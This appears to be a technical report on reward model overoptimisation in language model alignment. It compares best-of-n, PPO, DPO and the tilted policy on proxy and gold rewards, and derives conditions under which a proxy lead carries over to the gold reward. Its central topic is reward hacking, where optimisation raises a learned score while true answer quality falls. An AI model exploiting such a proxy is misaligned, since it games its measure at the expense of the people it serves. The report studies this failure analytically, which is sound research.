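# Does a Lead on the Proxy Reward Carry Over to the Gold Reward? Comparing Methods under Overoptimisation

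## Reward models, gold rewards and overoptimisation

A language model trained only on text predicts likely continuations, which may be unhelpful, false or rude. Developers therefore collect judgments about which answers people prefer and use them to steer the model towards such answers. People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so most methods use a score that stands in for their judgments, called the proxy reward. It is easy to measure how far a method raises the proxy reward, but checking whether the answers have improved requires a second standard that the method did not optimise.

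### Training a reward model on comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and much later work copies their procedure. They hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer, which normally predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y.

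The training assumes a link between scores and choices known as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstration answers had a mean score of 0.

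Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly, and the people whose preferences they learn don't always agree. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on another, the models correctly predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### Best-of-n and the distance from the reference policy

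The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model's weights. It draws n answers to a prompt from the reference policy (the model before any optimisation, seen as a probability distribution over answers), scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n optimises the proxy reward more strongly.

To put "harder" on a scale that other methods can share, researchers measure how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short:

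$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a sense of size, take a policy that keeps only a set of answers holding one eighth of the reference policy's probability, and keeps their relative frequencies. Every answer it gives has become eight times as likely, so its KL is log 8, about 2.08 nats.

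Best-of-8 is gentler than that, because a mediocre answer can still win a weak draw. If no two answers tie and none comes up twice, the winner's rank, expressed as a fraction u between 0 and 1, has density $nu^{n-1}$ where the reference policy has density 1. The KL is then the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and since $\log u$ averages −1/n for the winner, it comes to

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

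For n = 8 this gives about 1.20 nats. The growth is slow: 1,000 draws reach about 5.9 nats and 60,000 about 10.

Researchers treated this formula as exact for years, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. At n = 8 the true divergence is 0.67 nats. The formula is close when answers seldom repeat among the n draws, as expected with long free-form text, but it can be far too high for prompts with only a handful of short answers.

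### PPO and DPO

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. Under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm, the model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a limit on how far the policy can shift in a single step. Thousands of small steps can still add up to a long journey, so developers commonly subtract a penalty and maximise

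$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty for exactly this reason, to restrain overoptimisation of the reward model.

The best solution to the penalised objective is the tilted policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. PPO only approximates this policy.

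Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), rearranges that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. If π is the tilted policy for some reward r, then $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the Z(x) term, because both answers in a pair share the same prompt. The result is a loss in the policy's own probabilities, which ordinary supervised training on the preference pairs can minimise. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, because the log-ratio between the policy and the reference serves as the reward.

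### Rising proxy, falling quality

All of these methods optimise a score fitted to a finite set of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of what happens when such a score is optimised too far. They trained summarisers with PPO at a range of KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Overoptimisation is the range in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

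Using human judges is affordable for a few points on a curve, but much less so for whole curves. Each point needs many labels because the differences between neighbouring policies are small, and a study that varies the reward model or the amount of data needs a new curve for every setting. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) drew 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts in its best-of-n evaluation, which makes 12.5 million answers to score. Generating these answers and scoring them with two reward models takes about 700 GPU-hours.

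Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a model. Their experiment runs as follows.

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues as the gold model and let its score, the gold reward, count as the truth.
2. A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. The answer with the higher gold score always won, with no randomness. They set 10% of the pairs aside for validation.
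3. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The training data recorded only which answer had won each pair, not the gold scores.
4. They optimised against one proxy at a time, with best-of-n or with PPO, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model at many values of KL.
5. Afterwards they put the scores on comparable scales. They shifted every reward so that the initial policy averaged 0, gave the gold scores unit variance, and stretched or shrank each proxy until its score differences best matched the gold model's degree of confidence on validation pairs.

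The last step matters for reading the gap between the proxy and gold rewards on a common axis. It does not affect how policies rank on either reward, because shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive number cannot change which of two policies scores higher.

As KL grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Simple formulas in the square root of KL fit the gold curves well. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data did better, but with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size hardly beat chance.

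Gao and colleagues also print what best-of-n returned for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy had only 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer returned | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
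| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten draws, the search selects the right answer, but with more draws it selects the tornado instead. The gold scores vary irregularly, which is normal for a single prompt; the smooth rise and fall appears in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, so "gold" refers to a particular model's score, not to correctness.

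### Why the gold reward turns down

An error in the proxy does not necessarily make the gold reward decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n under it does no harm at any n.

Random error in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but does not make it level off or fall. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for high noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is then a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the proxy reward. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, the expected gold gain is half the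 proxy gain.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was fitted on. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. Strong optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. They offer this as an interpretation of their curves and did not test it separately.

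The same pattern has appeared well outside their setting. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run on medical questions that used rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) instead of a learned reward model. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The proxy is harder to identify in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight late drop in one of their experiments and asked whether it was overoptimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work in which DPO and related methods degrade similarly at higher KL.

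### The same design in 2026

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the synthetic experiment in 2023 with open models, using a 7B gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and reproduced the qualitative result. They also ran a version in which they flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Their largest training set held 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. Instead of training a policy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts for evaluation. They applied best-of-n to this pool and approximated the tilted policy by giving each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Both methods used the same answers and the same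 proxy and gold scores, so any difference in their results comes from how they select answers. The peak gold reward grew approximately as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain of the same size takes many more comparisons than the last.

A month later, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the design to creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their 32B gold judge and their proxies of 0.6B to 14B compare two stories and pick the better one, whereas earlier reward models gave each answer a numerical score. They trained policies with online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories throughout training and the proxy judges each pair.

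Such a setup can be used to compare two methods. Beirami and colleagues describe the usual comparison, which plots each method's expected reward against its KL divergence. Outside the laboratory, developers usually have a cheap proxy and few human judgments, so they can plot a full curve only for the proxy reward.

In the riddle, best-of-100 beat best-of-10 on the proxy reward but lost to it on the gold reward, which is a first reason for caution. However, the two policies were at different distances from the reference, and a fair comparison would hold that distance fixed. Suppose methods A and B optimise the same proxy and stop at the same KL, with A ahead on the proxy reward. Is A also ahead on the gold reward? And if A leads on the proxy reward at every KL, does that determine their order on the gold reward at any KL?

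## What it means for one method's reward curve to lie above another's

People say "A outperforms B" both when A leads at every KL and when A leads at the single KL where the two methods stopped, but the first result is much stronger. Before comparing proxy curves with gold curves, we need to define exactly what it means for one curve to lie above another and decide what the two methods should have in common at each point.

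### Dominance and the claims that resemble it

Take a reward R, which may be the proxy or the gold reward. Let $R_A(k)$ be the expected reward, as an average over prompts, of the policy that method A produces at KL k, and define $R_B(k)$ in the same way. Method A dominates method B on the range from $k_0$ to $k_1$ if

$$R_A(k) \ge R_B(k) \ \text{ for every } k \in [k_0, k_1], \qquad R_A(k) > R_B(k) \ \text{ for at least one such } k.$$

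Anyone who claims dominance has to specify the reward and the KL range. A can dominate B on the proxy reward while B dominates A on the gold reward, and a lead up to 5 nats does not imply a lead at 10. Both methods must also reach every KL in the range. Because the curves are averages over prompts, a dominant method can still give the worse answer to many individual prompts.

Papers often instead report a higher peak, a higher reward at one chosen KL, or a higher reward at the end of training. The following gold rewards, invented for illustration, show how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

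| Method | KL 1 | KL 2 | KL 4 | KL 8 | KL 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | not reached | not reached |

A has the highest peak. It beats B at KL 4 but loses to B at KL 8, so their curves cross somewhere in between and neither lies above the other over the whole table. Someone who compared only the last checkpoints would rank B first, at 0.9 against 0.4.

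A scores higher than C at every KL that C reaches, so A dominates C on their common range. But C's final checkpoint scores 1.1 and A's scores 0.4, because C stopped before overoptimisation set in. Dominance means that A scores at least as high as C at every KL in the range, so A's peak there is also at least as high. It doesn't determine which final checkpoint scores higher, because that also depends on when each run ended.

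Which claim matters depends on what a developer can measure. The peak gold reward matters if the developer has enough human judgments to find the best checkpoint. A developer who trains until the proxy reward stops rising will get something close to the final checkpoint, even if an earlier one was better, so the gold reward at the end of training matters more.

Measured curves also have errors in both reward and KL. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scored each policy on 2,048 prompts but estimated its KL from only 256. An error in KL moves a point sideways, which looks like a difference in reward where the curve is steep. Dominance requires a lead at many points at once, so a narrow lead can easily fail at one of them by chance.

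### One run or the best of many

Researchers can get a curve from a single training run by saving checkpoints and measuring each one. They can also train many times with different settings and keep the highest reward found at each KL, which gives the upper envelope of the sweep. A third option is to plot only finished runs. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) does this, tracing each method's frontier with converged models at six values of β, the parameter that keeps the policy near the reference.

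An envelope takes the maximum of noisy measurements, so it favours the method that had more runs, each of which is another chance to score high by luck. Comparing single runs favours the method whose default settings happen to suit the task, and may badly understate how well another method could do with tuning.

The choice of which runs to plot can change how two methods compare. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on a safety task with 13 settings of PPO and 13 of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt). For every run, they recorded the largest gain in reward within the same range of KL. The best GRPO run gained 2.117 and the best PPO run 2.084, so a plot of the best runs would suggest that the two methods are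 about equally good. The median GRPO run gained 2.066 and the median PPO run 1.698, so a plot of typical runs would put GRPO clearly ahead. PPO's worst run gained 0.918, while no GRPO run gained less than 1.886.

Tang and colleagues compared an online method, which like online DPO uses a proxy to judge new answers throughout training, with an offline method, which learns from a fixed set of pairs. They ran the online method with one fixed group of settings, but for the offline method they pooled runs with different learning rates, values of β and training lengths. The online method came out ahead even though the additional runs helped the offline method, which makes the result more convincing. However, the fixed settings came partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on one of the four tasks.

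Another problem with an envelope of gold rewards is that finding the best settings at each KL requires gold scores. A developer who has only the proxy would pick the run with the highest proxy reward at each KL, and that run's gold reward may be well below the envelope.

### What the horizontal axis holds equal

KL is one of several quantities that a comparison could hold fixed. Another is compute, which changes the comparison considerably because best-of-n has to generate n answers each time someone uses it, while PPO is trained only once. Researchers could also hold the proxy reward fixed and ask which method achieves a higher gold reward.

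Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n on both KL and proxy reward. When reward is plotted against KL, PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and it reaches a much higher KL before the gold reward declines. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

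PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. At first, PPO needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

The choice of axis alone can therefore change which method leads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that best-of-n has a proxy reward of 1.0 and a gold reward of 0.6 at 4 nats. PPO has a proxy reward of 0.4 and a gold reward of 0.2 at 4 nats, rising to 1.0 and 0.7 by 30 nats. Best-of-n leads on the gold reward by 0.4 when the methods are compared at an equal KL of 4 nats, but PPO leads by 0.1 when they are compared at an equal proxy reward of 1.0.

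Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to either reward, and those changes still increase KL. A tiny but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while increasing KL only slightly.

The wasted KL can be large. Suppose each answer contains ten words that have both a British and an American spelling, and the reference policy picks each spelling by an independent fair coin flip. A policy that always picks the American spelling has moved 10 log 2, or about 6.9 nats, from the reference. That is further than best-of-1,000 moves, yet both rewards may be unchanged.

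Tang and colleagues argue for using KL as a common budget. Online methods use more computation than offline ones because they generate answers during training and need an additional model to judge them, so it is hard to compare the two by computation. KL measures how far any policy has drifted from its starting point, whatever the algorithm and settings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add that drift matters because KL stands in for how much of the original model's general ability survives.

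These arguments treat KL as a measure of what the model loses by moving away from the original, while the objection from Gao and colleagues concerns KL as a measure of how hard a method has optimised. A developer who wants the model to stay close to the original can reasonably count every nat, including those a method wastes. But KL is only a rough measure of the loss, since the model in the spelling example would move 6.9 nats without losing any ability.

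A more basic reason to put KL on the axis is that it also allows methods to differ in proxy reward at the point of comparison. If the axis is the proxy reward, methods are compared at equal proxy reward, so none can lead on it and a ranking reversal is impossible by definition. Gao and colleagues found a difference at equal KL when a KL penalty raised PPO's proxy reward without measurably improving its gold reward.

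Researchers who choose KL as the horizontal axis still have to estimate each method's KL accurately. The usual formula for best-of-n gives only an upper bound, so it can shift the best-of-n curve to the right and make the method look less efficient than it is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the more accurate estimate that Beirami and colleagues proposed.

Which method's curve is higher can also depend on whether the vertical axis shows win rate or mean reward. Tang and colleagues plotted win rate, the share of prompts on which a gold preference model favours the policy's answer over a fixed baseline's. For example, a policy that scores 0.1 above the baseline on every prompt has a win rate of 100% and an average lead of 0.1. A policy that scores 2 above the baseline on 60% of prompts and 0.5 below it on the rest has a win rate of only 60%, but an average lead of 1.0.

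### The highest proxy reward possible at each KL

On the proxy reward, the tilted policy's curve lies above all others. This policy maximises the proxy reward minus β times the KL, so it gives the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL.

Take a single prompt and write $\pi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ for the tilted policy. Let π be any other policy, from PPO, best-of-n or anywhere else. Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi_\beta$ gives

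$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)} = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \log Z.$$

Now average both sides over answers drawn from π, multiply by β and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \beta\log Z + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The same equation holds for the tilted policy itself, with a last term of zero. Subtracting one from the other leaves

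$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) + \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

If π has the same KL from the reference as the tilted policy, the bracket is zero and the shortfall of π is exactly β times its divergence from the tilted policy. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. If π has a smaller KL, the bracket is positive and the shortfall is greater than β times the divergence. Averaging the equation over prompts with the same β gives the same result for average KL, even if π distributes its KL across prompts differently from the tilted policy.

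Small values of β correspond to large KL, so varying β traces out the whole ceiling. Its height has an exact formula too. Putting the reference policy in place of π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big],$$

which is the central theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The sum in brackets is known as the Jeffreys divergence.

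Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so the ceiling has to be estimated. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate it without any training.

1. They draw n answers to each prompt from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. For a chosen β, they weight each answer in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, so that high-scoring answers count for more.
3. The weighted average of the scores estimates the tilted policy's reward. Subtracting the plain average gives the gain.
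4. The weighted average divided by β, minus the logarithm of the plain average of $e^{r/\beta}$, estimates the KL.
5. They repeat the calculation for values of β from 0.01 to 10, using the same answers each time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per prompt for their main results, but found that about 1,000 gave nearly the same curve over most of the range. With 10 or 100 answers, the estimated ceiling was too low and ended too early. It ended early because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one of the n answers, which gives an estimated KL of log n. The estimate therefore can't extend beyond 4.6 nats with 100 answers or 6.9 nats with 1,000. On the safety task, the published ceiling ends at 9.14 nats, just short of the 10,000-answer limit of log 10,000, or 9.21 nats.

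Within that range, the ceiling reached a gain of 2.764 and best-of-n reached 2.722. The best GRPO and PPO runs reached 2.117 and 2.084, about three quarters of the ceiling. These gains were all measured with the reward model that the methods were optimising, so they show how the methods rank on the proxy reward only.

The tilted policy has the highest curve for whatever reward is used to tilt it, sensible or not. If a reward model always scored longer answers higher, its tilted policy would be the most efficient way of making answers longer. The derivation never uses the gold reward, so it can't show where the tilted policy's gold curve lies.

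### DPO's claim to dominate PPO

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO's trade-off between reward and KL "strictly dominates" PPO's. Whether this claim is about the proxy or the gold reward depends on how the experiment used each score.

The task was to continue the opening of a film review so that the review sounded positive. Rafailov and colleagues sampled several continuations of each opening from the reference policy and used an existing sentiment classifier to pick the better of two. They trained the DPO policy directly on these pairs. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs and then optimised its score. They made 22 runs across all the methods, varying how far the policy could move from the reference policy, and measured checkpoints during training. The reward on their plot is the sentiment classifier's score.

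The same classifier thus labelled the training data and provided the scores plotted on the curve. Neither DPO nor ordinary PPO optimised its score directly; both were trained using only its labels for which continuation was better. The classifier served as the gold reward, as the 6B model does for Gao and colleagues, so the claim is about gold reward. It covers the range of KL that the runs reached, on a gold reward that measures only how positive a review sounds.

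Rafailov and colleagues also gave PPO the classifier's score to optimise, and DPO still came out ahead. For that version of PPO, the proxy and the gold reward are the same. By the derivation above, no method could beat a perfect optimiser of that score at the same KL, so these PPO runs must have fallen short of their ceiling, much as the runs of Monteiro Paes and colleagues did. DPO's lead is evidence of how poorly PPO optimised in this experiment, and it can't show that learning from pairs is better than having the true reward.

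Later papers kept the film-review test and the classifier as the standard. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that both versions of its method achieve a better trade-off than DPO, as measured by the classifier's score. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* also treats a sentiment classifier as the ground truth.

DPO's lead over ordinary PPO doesn't show whether a proxy lead carries over to the gold reward, because the two methods didn't share a proxy. PPO optimised a separate reward model, while DPO's policy is automatically the tilted policy for its own log-ratio reward, whatever the quality of its answers. To test this, researchers need to compare two methods that optimise the same reward model, and measure both the proxy and the gold reward at each KL.

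## When a lead on the proxy must carry over to the gold reward

An experiment can show that a proxy lead carried over to the gold reward in one setting, but knowing in advance that it will carry over requires an assumption about how the two rewards are related. The strongest assumption guarantees that a lead carries over for every pair of policies, and the weakest guarantees it for only one pair. Derivations without a named source are original to this report and use only the definitions already given.

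### Rewards that never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie on either reward doesn't count. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and the ranking can't reverse, whichever methods are compared.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always follows a fixed list of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks one list above another that is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

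Even the first proxy becomes hackable once the robot is allowed to act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Language models also sample their answers, so the relevant result is the one for stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy the same expected value, and equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order.

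Their short proof mixes policies. For one prompt, where a policy is a probability distribution over answers, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose the proxy and the gold reward are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy then maximises both, since otherwise the best policy for the proxy and the best policy for the gold reward would form a reversed pair. In the same way, some policy minimises both.
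2. Build a mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise in a straight line from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Take any other policy π. One value of λ gives a mixture with the same proxy reward as π, and one value gives a mixture with the same gold reward.
4. If these two values differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, which contradicts step 1. The two values must therefore be equal.

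Every policy thus lies the same fraction of the way from minimum to maximum on both rewards, so the gold reward of each answer is a constant plus a positive multiple of its proxy score. When curves average over many prompts, the multiple must be the same for every prompt, though the constant can vary.

A lead on the proxy may therefore fail to carry over even if the proxy ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and gold rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 1. A policy that gives the best answer 45% of the time and the worst answer otherwise has a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher gold reward, 1.35.

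Considering only sensible policies doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for policies whose proxy reward is close to the best possible and for policies that are nearly deterministic. In a summary for the Alignment Forum, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse adds policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, so limiting KL doesn't solve the problem either. Unhackable pairs that are neither trivial nor equivalent do exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, but Skalse expects this to be of little practical use because the proof only perturbs one reward slightly to get the other.

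Almost no learned reward model will meet this condition, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive as a test of a reasonable proxy. But a proxy fails it by ranking even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the gold reward. That pair may include policies that no training method would produce, or its two policies may be at very different KL. Comparing two reward curves involves only one pair of policies at each KL, so weaker conditions can be enough.

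### Methods that use only the proxy score

Best-of-n (with ties broken at random) and the tilted policy both multiply the reference probability of an answer by a factor that depends only on its proxy score. So answers with the same score keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference policy.

For a given prompt, let g(s) be the mean gold reward of the reference policy's answers with proxy score s, and let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy π returns an answer with that score. For any method of this type,

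$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{gold}] = \sum_s P_\pi(s)\, g(s).$$

The gold reward now depends only on how often each score occurs and on the function g. If g is a rising straight line, $g(s) = a + bs$ with b > 0, then A's gold lead is b times its proxy lead, and the ranking carries over at every KL. This condition is weaker than unhackability, because answers with the same score may have very different gold rewards, as long as the average gold reward at each score lies on the line.

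When the gold reward X and the independent noise Z are both normal, as in the earlier example of random error, g is such a line. The formula of Gao and colleagues is

$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

A's gold lead is therefore smaller than its proxy lead but has the same sign. The formula also holds approximately when the gold reward is normal and the noise stays within narrow bounds. But with many prompts, the slope has to be about the same for all of them. A method that leads on the proxy where the noise is large and trails where it is small can have a higher average proxy reward but a lower average gold reward.

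Whether selecting for a higher proxy score raises the gold reward depends heavily on the distribution of the proxy's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that are independent of the gold reward but heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Answers are selected if their proxy score exceeds a threshold, which is then raised. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold reward, the average gold reward of the selected answers falls back to the average of all answers, because an extreme proxy score is almost always due to an extreme error. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average keeps rising.

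The heavy-tailed case also implies that g falls somewhere. With independent errors, good answers are more likely than bad ones to pass any given threshold, so the selected answers start out better than average. If g never fell, raising the threshold could not lower their average gold reward, but in this case it does. Independent errors therefore don't guarantee that g is increasing.

To look for heavy tails in real reward models, Kwa and colleagues used the Starling 7B reward model to score 16,000 passages generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although only the scores can be observed, not the errors. Kwa and colleagues also think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

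### When g rises but is not a straight line

If higher-scoring answers are better on average, but by uneven amounts, method A's lead on the proxy must carry over to the gold reward when its proxy scores first-order stochastically dominate method B's. This means that for every threshold t, A returns an answer scoring above t at least as often as B does. A higher mean proxy score is not enough, as the three-answer example showed.

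To see why this works, list the possible scores as $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_m$ and rewrite the average of g as a sum of steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s)] = g(s_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{m} \big(g(s_i) - g(s_{i-1})\big)\, P_\pi(s \ge s_i).$$

If g is increasing, every step is positive, and A is at least as likely as B to reach each one, so A's gold reward is at least as high as B's. But if B clears some threshold more often than A, B has the higher gold reward when g jumps at that threshold and is nearly flat elsewhere. A's lead is therefore guaranteed to carry over for every increasing g only if A stochastically dominates B.

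*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-n meets the condition as n grows. If u is the fraction of reference answers that score lower than a given answer, best-of-100 returns that answer $10u^{90}$ times as often as best-of-10. This ratio rises with u, which implies stochastic dominance. So if g is increasing, a larger n can't lower the gold reward.

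But best-of-100 is also further from the reference policy than best-of-10. At equal KL, stochastic dominance can never separate two different policies if the one that should lose is best-of-n or the tilted policy. Let b(s) be the factor by which B multiplies the reference probability of answers with score s. For both of these methods, b increases with s. If A's score distribution dominates B's, then

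$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,\text{ref}) &= \mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B) + \mathbb{E}_A[\log b(s)]\\ &\ge \mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B) + \mathbb{E}_B[\log b(s)]\\ &= \mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B) + \mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,\text{ref}).\end{aligned}$$

The middle step applies stochastic dominance to log b, an increasing function of the score. If A and B have the same KL from the reference, KL(A‖B) must be zero, so A and B are the same policy. Therefore, whenever two such methods differ at equal KL, some increasing g reverses their proxy ranking. A developer who knows only that better scores mean better answers on average can't be certain of the gold ranking.

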